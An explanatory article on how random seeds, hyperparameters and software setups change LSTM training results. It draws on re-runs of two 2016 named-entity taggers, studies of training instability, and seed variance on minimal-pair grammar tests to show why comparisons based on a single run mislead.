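# Seed and Hyperparameter Variance in LSTM Results, and How to Compare Models Fairly

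## LSTMs, training runs and the scores that are compared

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network for sequences such as sentences, sound or sensor readings. It reads the sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in 1997, and by the mid-2010s it led in language modelling, speech recognition and the tagging of words in text. Transformers, which process all positions of a text together instead of passing a memory along, have since displaced LSTMs in large language models. LSTMs remain in use for time series, as the memory of agents that see only part of their surroundings, and in controlled studies that need a network small enough to train many times. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) combines the last two uses in 188 training runs of small game-playing agents, some with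 an LSTM and some without, all on one laptop processor.

Training an LSTM uses random numbers, so training the same network twice usually gives two different scores. The network's size and other settings also affect the score. Comparing two designs therefore requires working out how much of the difference in their scores comes from the designs themselves.

Two papers from March 2016 show the difficulty. Both describe LSTM systems for named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, organisations and places in text, and both report an F1 score (defined below; higher is better) on the same English news data. Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*, reported 90.94. Ma and Hovy (2016), in *End-to-end Sequence Labeling via Bi-directional LSTM-CNNs-CRF*, reported 91.21 and claimed "significant improvements" over several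 earlier neural systems, including Lample's. The comparison used only one score for each system. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, later retrained both systems many times, changing only the random numbers, and concluded that Lample's was better.

### The LSTM cell

At step $t$ an LSTM layer receives an input vector $x_t$ of length $d$; for text, this is a list of numbers that stands for a word. The layer also has its own output from the previous step, $y_{t-1}$, and its memory from the previous step, the cell state $c_{t-1}$. Both of these have length $h$. The number $h$ is the cell size, which many papers call the hidden size or the number of units. The layer then computes:

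$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i y_{t-1} + b_i) \quad \text{(input gate)}$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f y_{t-1} + b_f) \quad \text{(forget gate)}$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o y_{t-1} + b_o) \quad \text{(output gate)}$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + R_g y_{t-1} + b_g) \quad \text{(candidate)}$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \quad \text{(new cell state)}$$
$$y_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) \quad \text{(output)}$$

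Each $W$ is a matrix of input weights with $h$ rows and $d$ columns, each $R$ is an $h \times h$ matrix of recurrent weights, and each $b$ is a vector of $h$ biases. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes every element to between 0 and 1, tanh squeezes it to between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. (Many papers write $h_t$ for the output. The letter $y$ keeps it apart from the cell size.)

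A gate value near 1 lets through the number it multiplies, and a value near 0 blocks it. Suppose a unit's memory holds 0.8. With a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of −0.4, the new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.52. With an output gate of 1, the unit outputs tanh(0.52), about 0.48.

The addition in the fifth equation is central to the design. In a plain recurrent network, the training signal shrinks or grows at every step back through the sequence, and after many steps it has often vanished. Adding to the memory instead of recomputing it lets the signal through almost unchanged. The 1997 version had no forget gate, but later researchers added one so that the cell could clear its memory. Neubig (2017) notes in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* that most people who write "LSTM" now mean the version with a forget gate.

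The name "LSTM" covers several variants. Ma and Hovy used the equations above. Lample and colleagues set the forget gate to one minus the input gate and fed the cell state directly into the gates. Both systems ran one LSTM forwards and another backwards over each sentence and put a conditional random field on top, which is a layer that scores whole sequences of labels instead of one label at a time.

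### Cell size and the number of weights

The three gates and the candidate each need one input matrix ($h \times d$ numbers), one recurrent matrix ($h \times h$) and one bias vector ($h$). These are the shapes that Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2016), in *LSTM*, list for the standard cell, leaving aside its optional direct connections from memory to gates. One layer therefore has

$$4\,(h(d+h)+h)$$

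weights. With $d = h = 650$ this gives 4 × (650 × 1,300 + 650) = 3,382,600. Doubling the cell size to 1,300 while the input stays at 650 gives 4 × (1,300 × 1,950 + 1,300) = 10,145,200, three times as many. A second layer stacked on top of that one takes 1,300 numbers as its input as well, and has 13,525,200 weights, four times the original.

The figure of 650 comes from a well-known language model in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014). This "medium" network has two LSTM layers of 650 units each and was trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words of newspaper text. The LSTM layers have 6,765,200 weights in total. The table that turns each of the 10,000 vocabulary words into 650 numbers adds another 6.5 million, and the output layer that predicts the next word adds more.

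Two networks with the same number of LSTM units can differ greatly in their total number of parameters. Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared a word-predicting network with a character-predicting one, each with a single layer of 1,000 LSTM units, and called the comparison "somewhat unfair" because the word network had many more parameters. For this reason, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, matched their networks on total parameters instead of hidden units.

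The number of weights can vary slightly with the software. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, adding an LSTM with 32 units and 32 inputs gave an agent 8,448 more weights, while the formula gives 8,320. The extra 128 match the second set of biases that PyTorch, which the study used, stores for each gate and the candidate.

### One training run

A run is one complete training of one network. Before it starts, the researcher fixes the hyperparameters, such as learning rate, dropout rate, number of layers and cell size. A configuration is one full set of hyperparameter values. The researcher also chooses a random seed or has the software generate one. The seed is the number that initializes the random number generator, and it determines every number the generator produces.

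The data come in three parts. The network learns its weights from the training set. The researcher uses the validation set (many papers say development set) to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training, and keeps the test set for the final score. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, describe the division behind the two 2016 scores, with 14,987 sentences for training, 3,466 for development and 3,684 for testing. They separated the development and test sets so that nobody would tune a system to the test data. The test articles date from December 1996 and the others from August of that year, so the validation sentences do not perfectly represent the test sentences.

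Ma and Hovy's settings show what happens in a run.

1. Draw the initial weights. Random numbers enter here. Ma and Hovy drew every entry of a matrix with $r$ rows and $c$ columns evenly from between $-\sqrt{6/(r+c)}$ and $+\sqrt{6/(r+c)}$, which for a 200 × 200 matrix means between −0.12 and 0.12. They set the biases to 0, except the forget gate's, which they set to 1 so that the cell starts out keeping most of its memory. The vectors for whole words came from an earlier project and were the same every time.

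2. Shuffle the training sentences. Random numbers enter again, usually at the start of every epoch, meaning every pass through the training set. Neubig gives the reason: if all the entertainment articles come last, the weights drift towards entertainment. Language models are often an exception. Zaremba and colleagues fed their text in its original order, because the memory left by one stretch of text was the starting point for the next.

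3. Apply dropout. This technique sets a random subset of the numbers flowing through the network to zero during training, which keeps the network from leaning too heavily on any of them. It draws new random masks throughout the run. At Ma and Hovy's rate of 0.5, each number has an even chance of vanishing.

4. Update the weights. The computer measures the error on a small batch of sentences, works out how the error changes with each weight, and moves every weight a short way in the direction that reduces it. The length of the move depends on the learning rate, which Ma and Hovy started at 0.015 and lowered after each epoch. With ten sentences to a batch, one epoch takes about 1,500 updates. This step makes no draws of its own, but each update starts from weights that earlier draws have shaped.

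5. Check the validation set and stop. After each epoch the researcher scores the current weights on the validation set and keeps the best so far. Greff and colleagues stopped after fifteen epochs without improvement, or after 150 in all. Ma and Hovy's best weights appeared at around epoch 50, some 75,000 updates in. This step involves no random draw either, though it decides which of the many sets of weights along the way becomes the result.

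6. Score the chosen weights on the test set, with dropout switched off. For a tagger this step is deterministic. It need not be for an agent: Reveron-Fonseca's agents chose their actions by random sampling, so the same weights could score differently when tested again.

Fixing the seed does not always make a run repeatable. Reveron-Fonseca reports that repeating a seed on the laptop reproduced the weights bit for bit, but Melis and colleagues found that it did not on a graphics processor. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding in the last digits, and thousands of updates can magnify the difference.

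### Perplexity, accuracy and F1

Perplexity measures a language model, a network that assigns a probability to each next word. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per word:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came at position $t$, and $N$ is the number of words. Suppose a text has three words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average negative log is 1.386, and its exponential is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Graves used the equivalent form, two to the power of the average number of bits per word; the three words cost 1, 2 and 3 bits, the average is 2, and the result is again 4. Lower is better. Zaremba and colleagues' medium network reached 82.7 on the Penn Treebank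 test set, and a larger one with 1,500 units per layer reached 78.4.

Accuracy is the share of labels that are right, so 19 correct tags out of 20 is 95%. It suits tasks where every word needs a label, such as marking parts of speech. Ma and Hovy also reported 97.55% on that task, against an earlier best of 97.50%. On a test set of 129,654 words, the improvement is about 65 words.

For names, accuracy misleads, since most words belong to no name. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder give the example "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", which with its full stop has seven tokens and three names. A system that labels every token "not a name" gets four of the seven right, an accuracy of 57%, and finds nothing. The competition therefore used F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the names marked by the system that are correct, and recall is the share of the names in the text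 that the system found. A name counts only if its boundaries and its type both match exactly. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a text has ten names and a system marks eight, six of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67.

Ma and Hovy's precision of 91.35 and recall of 91.06 give their published F1 score of 91.21, within rounding. The English test set has 5,648 names, so their system got about 5,143 right. If Lample's system marked about as many names in total, its score, which is 0.27 points lower, corresponds to about fifteen fewer correct names. Ma and Hovy also noted a lead of 0.01 points over the previous best result, 91.20, which by the same arithmetic is about half a name.

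### A model and a learning approach

*Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2018) distinguishes a model from a learning approach, two terms that are ordinarily conflated. A model is a set of trained weights produced by one training run. A learning approach is the whole procedure that produces it: the architecture, the quantity that training minimises, the method of updating the weights and, in a full account, how the researcher tuned the hyperparameters. Because the procedure uses random numbers, it can produce many different models, some better than others.

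A test score describes one trained model. The usual significance test also applies only to the trained models being compared. It treats the test sentences as a sample and is used to judge whether one set of weights would probably still beat the other on more text of the same kind. That is enough for someone who plans to download and use those weights, but someone who plans to train a tagger on their own data, perhaps in another language, needs to know which recipe tends to produce better models, and a single model from each recipe is weak evidence for that.

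Ma and Hovy claimed better results for their recipe, which modelled the characters of each word with a convolutional network where Lample and colleagues had used a second LSTM. But the two recipes also differed in cell size (200 units against 100), initial learning rate (0.015 against 0.01), batch size (ten sentences against one) and the source of their word vectors. Even if the 0.27-point difference had persisted after retraining, the convolutional network would have been only one of several possible causes.

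## How far the random seed alone moves a score

The more a recipe's scores vary from run to run, the weaker the evidence from a single model. To measure this variation, a researcher fixes the code, software libraries, data and every hyperparameter, then trains the network repeatedly with different seeds and records each test score. If everything else stayed fixed, the spread of the scores comes from the seed alone.

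### Re-running the two taggers

Reimers and Gurevych trained the two 2016 name taggers with different random seeds, using the code each team had released. They used 86 seeds for Ma and Hovy's system and 41 for Lample's, which needs more computing time.

| System | Published F1 | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 | 0.241 |
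| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 | 0.176 |

Over many runs, Lample's median score is 0.17 points higher, which reverses the published ranking. Lample's scores also vary less. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, gave p < 0.01, and a Brown–Forsythe test, which compares their spreads, gave p < 0.05.

None of the 86 runs reached Ma and Hovy's published score of 91.21, which is about 2.4 standard deviations above the median. If the scores follow a normal distribution, roughly one run in 110 would score that high, so the published result could be due to a lucky seed. It could also be due to a small difference between the released code and the setup used in the paper. Lample's published score of 90.94 is ordinary for that system, at 0.7 standard deviations above its median.

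In the new ranking, the medians are only 0.17 points apart, and scores from single runs vary by more than that. If both distributions are normal, Ma and Hovy's system would still score higher in about 28% of comparisons between one new run of each system. When Reimers and Gurevych changed only the character component and kept everything else equal, they found no significant difference on this task, so the reversal does not show that an LSTM processes characters better than a convolutional network.

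The best and worst runs of Ma and Hovy's system differ by one F1 point, or about 57 names on this test set. The difference is significant at p < 0.0001 even after correcting for the 86 seeds, so a researcher relying on a standard test would conclude that one run came from a better system, when only the seed had changed.

Many researchers train a model several times and report the run with the best validation score. This would have worked badly with Lample's system, where the run with the highest validation score, 94.44, scored only 90.31 on the test set, close to the worst of all 41 runs. The run with the second-highest validation score, 94.28, scored 91.00 on the test set. Across all the runs, the rank correlation between validation and test scores was 0.229, where 1 means the two scores rank the runs identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

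### Two seeds for each of 1,830 configurations

Because two systems on one dataset could be a special case, Reimers and Gurevych drew 1,830 configurations at random and trained each one twice with different seeds. The configurations varied in settings such as the number of LSTM layers, the units per layer, the dropout, the optimiser and the word vectors. They covered five tagging tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, chunking (marking phrases), entity recognition (marking generic mentions such as "U.S. president" as well as names) and event detection (finding words that denote events). For part-of-speech tagging, Reimers and Gurevych cut the training set to 500 sentences, because accuracy with the full set is so high that most further gains are probably due to chance.

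| Task | Configurations | Median difference | 95th percentile | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (accuracy) | 269 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| Chunking (F1) | 385 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Named entities (F1) | 406 | 0.38 | 1.08 | 2.59 |
| Entities, including generic (F1) | 405 | 0.72 | 2.10 | 8.23 |
| Events (F1) | 365 | 0.43 | 1.23 | 1.73 |

In over half of the configurations for named entity recognition, changing the random seed moved the score by more than 0.27 points, which was Ma and Hovy's entire published lead.

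These differences convert roughly into standard deviations, because the median absolute difference between two draws from the same normal distribution is 0.95 times the standard deviation. The 0.38 points for named entities therefore correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.40, well above the 0.24 and 0.18 of the two published systems. Randomly drawn configurations include many that tuning would rule out, and these may be less stable. A standard deviation measured at one configuration is therefore an unreliable estimate for another.

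The 8.23-point gap came from a network that scored 82.5 with one seed and 74.3 with the other. A normal distribution with the spread typical of that task would almost never produce a gap that large. It looks more like the result of a run that went wrong, and Reimers and Gurevych call it a rare extreme case, which someone who makes only three runs will probably never see.

Scores also vary with the seed for LSTMs that generate text. In *Exploring Variation of Results from Different Experimental Conditions*, Popović, Arvan and colleagues (2023) used 36 seeds to retrain an LSTM system that rewrites sentences in simpler English. They scored it with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the output matches a text simplified by a person. On a test set of only 360 sentences, BLEU ranged from 84.47 to 89.59, with a mean of 87.90 and a standard deviation of 1.18, while perplexity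 stayed between 10.12 and 10.63. The system's designers had reported that ready-made word vectors raised BLEU from 84.51 to 87.50. That three-point gain is smaller than the five-point range across seeds, and Popović and colleagues judged the differences too small for a clear conclusion.

### Why small differences grow

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, which is a measure of error that depends on all the weights. For a simple linear classifier the loss is convex, meaning it has one valley, and a well-run training procedure reaches the bottom from any starting point. A neural network's loss is non-convex and has many valleys. The seed affects which valley the weights end up in because it sets the starting point and many of the later steps.

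Two valleys in the training loss can be equally low and still give different test scores. Reimers and Gurevych cite earlier work that attributes this to the valleys' shape. The loss on new text has its valleys in slightly different places from the loss on the training text. This shift raises the error sharply in a narrow valley but hardly at all in a wide, flat one. This plausibly explains their results, though they did not measure the valleys of their own LSTMs.

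One might expect the initial weights to matter most, since they set the starting point. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested this by giving each source of randomness its own seed. Suppose $S_1$ controls the initial weights, $S_2$ the order of the data and $S_3$ the arithmetic of the graphics processor (GPU). To isolate the initial weights, they trained with

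$$(S_1, S_2, S_3) = (1,1,1),\ (2,1,1),\ \ldots,\ (100,1,1)$$

and took the standard deviation of the 100 scores. They then did the same for each of the other sources. The GPU needs separate treatment. Nvidia's cuDNN, a library of neural-network routines, normally runs in a fast mode whose results vary very slightly from one run to the next. Nobody can seed this variation. A researcher can only switch it off, at a cost of about 15% in speed.

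Their main test case was a 14-layer ResNet, a common type of image-recognition network, that sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes with about 90% accuracy. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, 0.23 when only the random cropping and flipping of training images varied, and 0.22 when the only variation came from cuDNN. When all of these varied at once, it was 0.26.

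If the four sources contributed independently, together they would give about 0.47, the square root of the sum of their squares. The observed 0.26 is barely more than any one of them gives alone. Summers and Dinneen attribute this to instability in training, which amplifies any disturbance, however small and whatever its origin, until the runs are about as far apart as they will ever get, so a second disturbance adds little.

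To test the explanation, they made the smallest change the computer could represent. They altered the last binary digit of one weight in the first layer, for example changing −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else identical. The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. The gap later nearly closed, and the networks finished at 90.0% and 90.12%. Over many such runs, each with a different digit altered, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points, nearly as much as from all the ordinary sources of variation together. Any two of these networks gave different answers for about one test image in ten, despite their similar accuracies.

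The same change to a linear model did not alter any test predictions. Adding a single hidden layer brought the variation back, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points.

Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment on the Penn Treebank with a quasi-recurrent network, which is similar to an LSTM but does more of its computation in parallel. Perplexity averaged about 75, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, whether they varied only the initial weights, only dropout and the other random operations during training, both together, or a single bit. The models still disagreed about the most likely next word at about 17% of positions. The study did not test an LSTM, so applying the finding to LSTMs is an inference from a similar network.

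Wider ResNets varied less between runs. From an eighth of the standard width to eight times that width, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 0.86 points to 0.13. Summers and Dinneen could not tell whether this was due to the width itself or to the wider networks' better performance. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the optimiser did not reduce the variation. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the standard deviation from 0.26 to 0.12, but took five times the compute. Averaging several snapshots from one training run takes less compute. It helped on most of the image tests, but its effect on the spread of perplexity was mixed.

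### When in training the differences arise

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when during training a disturbance has an effect. They trained a ResNet up to a chosen moment, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and then trained both networks on exactly the same sequence of data. They then measured how far the training loss rose along the straight line between the two final sets of weights, and called this rise the loss barrier. A barrier near zero means both networks ended in the same valley of the loss landscape.

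Nudging a single weight at the very start of training produced a clear barrier. Nudges of the same size made only 0.5% of the way through training produced much lower barriers. A wider, shallower network and a slower learning-rate warmup both made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the early sensitivity.

Two networks can also look different only because they hold the same neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues rearranged the neurons of one copy to match the other as well as they could, and the barriers stayed as high as before. This suggests that the two networks had learned different functions. The "butterfly effect" of the title is a loose comparison, because the gap between the networks would widen exponentially in a textbook chaotic system, and here it did not.

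An experiment by Summers and Dinneen seems to contradict the importance of the first moments of training. They trained networks identically at first, then let the random numbers differ. Even when the first 50 of 500 epochs were identical, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as if the runs had differed from the start. But Kwok and colleagues nudged the weights only once, while Summers and Dinneen let new random differences enter at every later step. The two experiments also measured different things, since two networks in the same valley can still have different test accuracies. Ordinary training is more like Summers and Dinneen's experiment, so starting every run from the same partly trained network is unlikely to remove much of the seed variance.

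### Whether a trained network keeps a trace of its initial weights

Evidence from 2026 shows that whether training erases the effect of the initial weights depends on what one measures, even if those weights matter no more than the data order.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale, or typical size, of the random initial weights. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 from 25 scales, with ten seeds for each, and measured the difference in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales. With plain gradient descent, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, the difference was 26.5 points, although the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the difference almost unchanged. Adam, AdamW and Muon, which adapt the size or direction of each step, reduced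 it to between 4.0 and 4.7 points, and a standard, well-tuned recipe reduced it to 0.0.

Das and colleagues averaged over seeds before comparing scales of the initial weights, so that last figure, a difference of zero between the averages, does not measure how much scores varied from seed to seed. The scale is also a hyperparameter that the researcher chooses, whereas the seed only determines which weights are drawn at that scale. The result suggests that a poorly tuned baseline may owe part of its low score to the initial scale.

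In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained transformer keeps a trace of its random initial weights. They fed 10,000 random sequences to an untrained transformer and selected the 50 dimensions of its last hidden layer with the highest average response. Then they trained the network and compared its responses in those dimensions with its responses before training. The correlation was small but consistently higher than the correlation with a network that had started from another seed, although the two sets of values overlapped. They used this difference to build a statistical test to identify models that differ only in their initial weights.

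These findings are compatible because the average score can stop depending on the starting point while the network's internals still retain a faint trace of it. Neither paper studied LSTMs, and a trace that takes thousands of probes to detect may not affect a test score at all.

More training does not reliably make the predictions of models trained with different seeds more alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models that differed only in their seed. Early in training, the predictions quickly became more alike. They then diverged sharply before slowly converging again. This second convergence was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. Predictions converged sooner for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rare words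 and content words.

### Traps in setting the seed

The simple experiment at the start of this section assumes that changing the seed changes everything random and nothing else. In practice, a new seed may leave some random elements unchanged, or it may change something that isn't random.

In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) report averages and standard deviations over three seeds for a model that answers questions about images. They say in an appendix that the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the shuffling of the training data, so all three runs saw the examples in the same order. They describe their standard deviations as a lower bound on the full seed variance and give a one-line fix, calling `transformers.set_seed` immediately before training begins. If the sources of randomness overlap here as they did in Summers and Dinneen's experiments, the fixed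 order will have changed the spread only a little, but this is a guess because Liu and Wu trained one added layer of an existing model instead of a whole network from scratch. Printing the first few training examples under two different seeds would reveal such a fault within a minute.

Results can also vary between runs that use the same seed. Training twice with one seed and comparing the two weight files can reveal this variation. Thomas did this in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, a blog post from April 2026, using a language model with 163 million parameters on eight GPUs. The two runs took place on different machines more than a month apart, and the files were identical bit for bit. In another project, Thomas had needed three extra PyTorch settings to force deterministic arithmetic.

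Thomas also separates the sources of randomness without rewriting the code, by setting one seed before creating the network and a second just before training begins. Varying only the second seed gave a standard deviation of 0.0087 in the test loss, and varying only the first gave 0.0121. Thomas concluded that most of the noise comes from the initial weights, but the groups are too small to support this. Each has three runs, and one run belongs to both. Even with fully separate groups of that size, one standard deviation would have to be about six times the other for the difference to be significant in the usual F test, and here the ratio is 1.4. Summers and Dinneen used 100 runs for each source and found the sources about equal.

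Two different designs start from different weights even when they share a seed. The random number generator produces numbers in a fixed order, and a design with more weights uses more of them. Thomas notes that adding bias terms to one part of the network changes the initial weights and leaves the generator in a different state when training starts. An LSTM with 200 units and one with 201 also start from different weights under seed 42, so sharing a seed does not cancel the noise in a comparison.

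Software versions can change a score without any training. Popović and colleagues scored the text released by the simplification system's designers, using the designers' own script. One team obtained a BLEU of 84.51 and the other 85.60, a difference they attributed to library versions and the computing environment. When the teams regenerated the text from the released weights, the scores were 86.53 and 86.61. These shifts are at least as large as the standard deviation between seeds, and they also affect comparisons between a new system and a score copied from an older paper.

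A run with a fixed, published seed is repeatable but not necessarily typical. As Reimers and Gurevych note, there is no reason to prefer one seed to another. With Ma and Hovy's tagger, fixing the seed of the worst run would give 89.99 every time, and fixing the seed of the best would give 91.00. The difference between those two seeds would probably not carry over to other data or hardware. Popović and colleagues recommend reporting every choice of method, keeping the software environment constant, and giving the average and variation of scores across seeds.

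## Why perplexity barely moves between runs while accuracy can swing

Perplexity can be nearly the same across a set of runs while accuracy varies widely. In *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation* (2019), Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues trained ten LSTM language models that differed only in their seeds. Perplexity on test text averaged 53.73, with a standard deviation of 0.16. But when they tested the same models on English grammar, the standard deviation of accuracy reached 12 percentage points on one kind of sentence. They treated this as a warning against reporting single runs.

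### Testing grammar with minimal pairs

*Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) introduced the grammar test, which consists of minimal pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that are otherwise as similar as possible, such as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh". A language model assigns each sentence a probability, the product of the probabilities of its words, and gets the pair right if the grammatical sentence has the higher probability. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

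Marvin and Linzen generated the sentences from templates, filling each slot with every combination of words from short lists. Ten of their 15 constructions test whether a verb agrees with its subject, and in six of these other words come between the two. Others test negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that normally need a negative word in the right place earlier in the sentence. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical, but "Most students have ever lived here" is not. The results for Kuncoro's ten LSTMs on some of the 15 constructions were:

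| Construction | Example | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author laughs | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Agreement across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Agreement across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims | 0.77 | 0.11 |
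| Simple negative polarity item | No students have ever lived here | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Negative polarity item across a relative clause | No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Average of all 15 constructions | | 0.85 | 0.02 |

The two largest standard deviations are big enough to change a conclusion. People whom Marvin and Linzen recruited online scored 0.85 on agreement across an object relative clause and 0.81 on negative polarity items across a relative clause. The average LSTM scores lower on both, but if the scores follow a normal distribution, about 23% of single runs would beat people on the first construction and about 31% on the second.

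Kuncoro and colleagues also trained ten LSTMs with 256 units instead of 650 on a fifth of the data. On negative polarity items across a relative clause, these smaller models averaged 0.82 accuracy, against 0.75 for the full models. With ten runs of each and standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.12, that difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be seed noise. On agreement across an object relative clause, the smaller models averaged 0.54 against 0.77, a difference of about five standard errors, which is too large to plausibly be seed noise.

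Most of this movement cancels out in the overall average, because a seed that does badly on one construction does not do badly on all of them. If the 15 constructions varied independently, their individual standard deviations would give the average a standard deviation of about 0.013, which is not much lower than the reported 0.02. A few runs could therefore be enough to measure how good an LSTM is at grammar in general, but a claim about one construction needs more.

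### From a steady loss to an unsteady accuracy

A standard deviation of 0.16 around a perplexity of 53.73 corresponds to about 0.003 nats (units of natural-log probability) around an average loss of 3.98 nats per word. Training minimises this same loss on the training text, so every run moves towards a low value, whatever its seed. The score is also an average over a great many words, so differences between runs on individual words can cancel. Summers and Dinneen found many such differences with their quasi-recurrent networks.

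Minimal-pair accuracy discards the size of the difference between two probabilities and keeps only its sign. Suppose that, after "The farmer that the parents love", one run gives "swims" a probability of 0.011 and "swim" 0.010, and another run gives the reverse. The loss on the correct word changes by 0.095 nats. If such a sentence comes up once in 10,000 words of test text, the average loss changes by about 0.00001 nats and a perplexity of 53.73 changes by about 0.0005. The accuracy on that pair changes from 1 to 0. (These probabilities are invented for illustration.)

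Small changes to the test sentences can also flip many pairs. In *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020) trained LSTM language models in five languages and translated part of Marvin and Linzen's English test into the other four. When they capitalised the first letter of each English test sentence, average accuracy on agreement across a subject relative clause rose from 0.60 to 0.84 without any retraining. This is probably because a capitalised "The" nearly always starts a sentence, so the noun after it is usually the subject. The standard deviation across random initialisations on this construction was 0.06, a quarter of that gain.

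Training does little to settle such cases, because the relevant sentences are rare. Marvin and Linzen point out that most sentences are grammatically simple and that a model can predict most words from the few words before them, so perplexity mainly reflects knowledge of common phrases and meanings. They cite an earlier comparison in which an attention-based network had slightly better perplexity than an LSTM but made three times as many errors on difficult agreement. Many sets of weights can therefore have almost the same loss but treat a rare construction differently, and the seed helps determine which set a run reaches.

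Similarly, Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs with different seeds made less similar predictions for rare words at the end of training than at the start, when every network gave nearly equal probability to every word. The loss on rare words still fell almost continuously, so each network got better at predicting them, but in a different way.

### Why thousands of test items do not average out the noise

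Small margins and rare constructions explain why a single pair is unstable, but not why accuracy over a large test set has a standard deviation of 0.12 across seeds. Marvin and Linzen's set for negative polarity items across a relative clause has 31,680 sentences, or 15,840 pairs. If each pair succeeded or failed independently with probability 0.75, the standard deviation would be only about 0.003.

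The pairs are not independent. They share templates and words, so a weakness with one word affects every sentence that contains it. One of Marvin and Linzen's networks was right every time on sentences with "himself" and "themselves" but only 49% of the time on sentences with "herself". In the pairs for negative polarity items, the two sentences also begin with different words, so a model may prefer the ungrammatical one because it opens with a more common phrase. If a seed shifts a model's preference between "No authors that the" and "The authors that no", the shift probably affects thousands of pairs at once.

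Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, show how to separate the two sources of variance. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a model gets item $i$ right and 0 if it does not, with the randomness coming from the seed. For a test of $K$ items,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{K^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j).$$

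The first term is what independent items would produce. The second comes from items that change together. To simplify, suppose that every item has the same probability $p$ of being right and that every two items have the same correlation $r$. Each variance is then $p(1-p)$, each covariance is $r\,p(1-p)$, and there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs of items, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{p(1-p)\,[1+(K-1)r]}{K}.$$

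Suppose $K = 1{,}000$ and $p = 0.75$. With independent items, $r = 0$ and the standard deviation is 0.014. A correlation of 0.08 raises it to 0.12, the value that Kuncoro and colleagues observed. They did not measure the correlation, so this example shows only that a weak one would be enough to produce that value.

Adding more items of the same kind barely reduces the standard deviation. As $K$ grows, it approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)\,r}$, which is 0.12 in this example. Going from 1,000 items to 15,840 changes it by less than 0.001. Only more runs or more varied items can make the estimate more precise.

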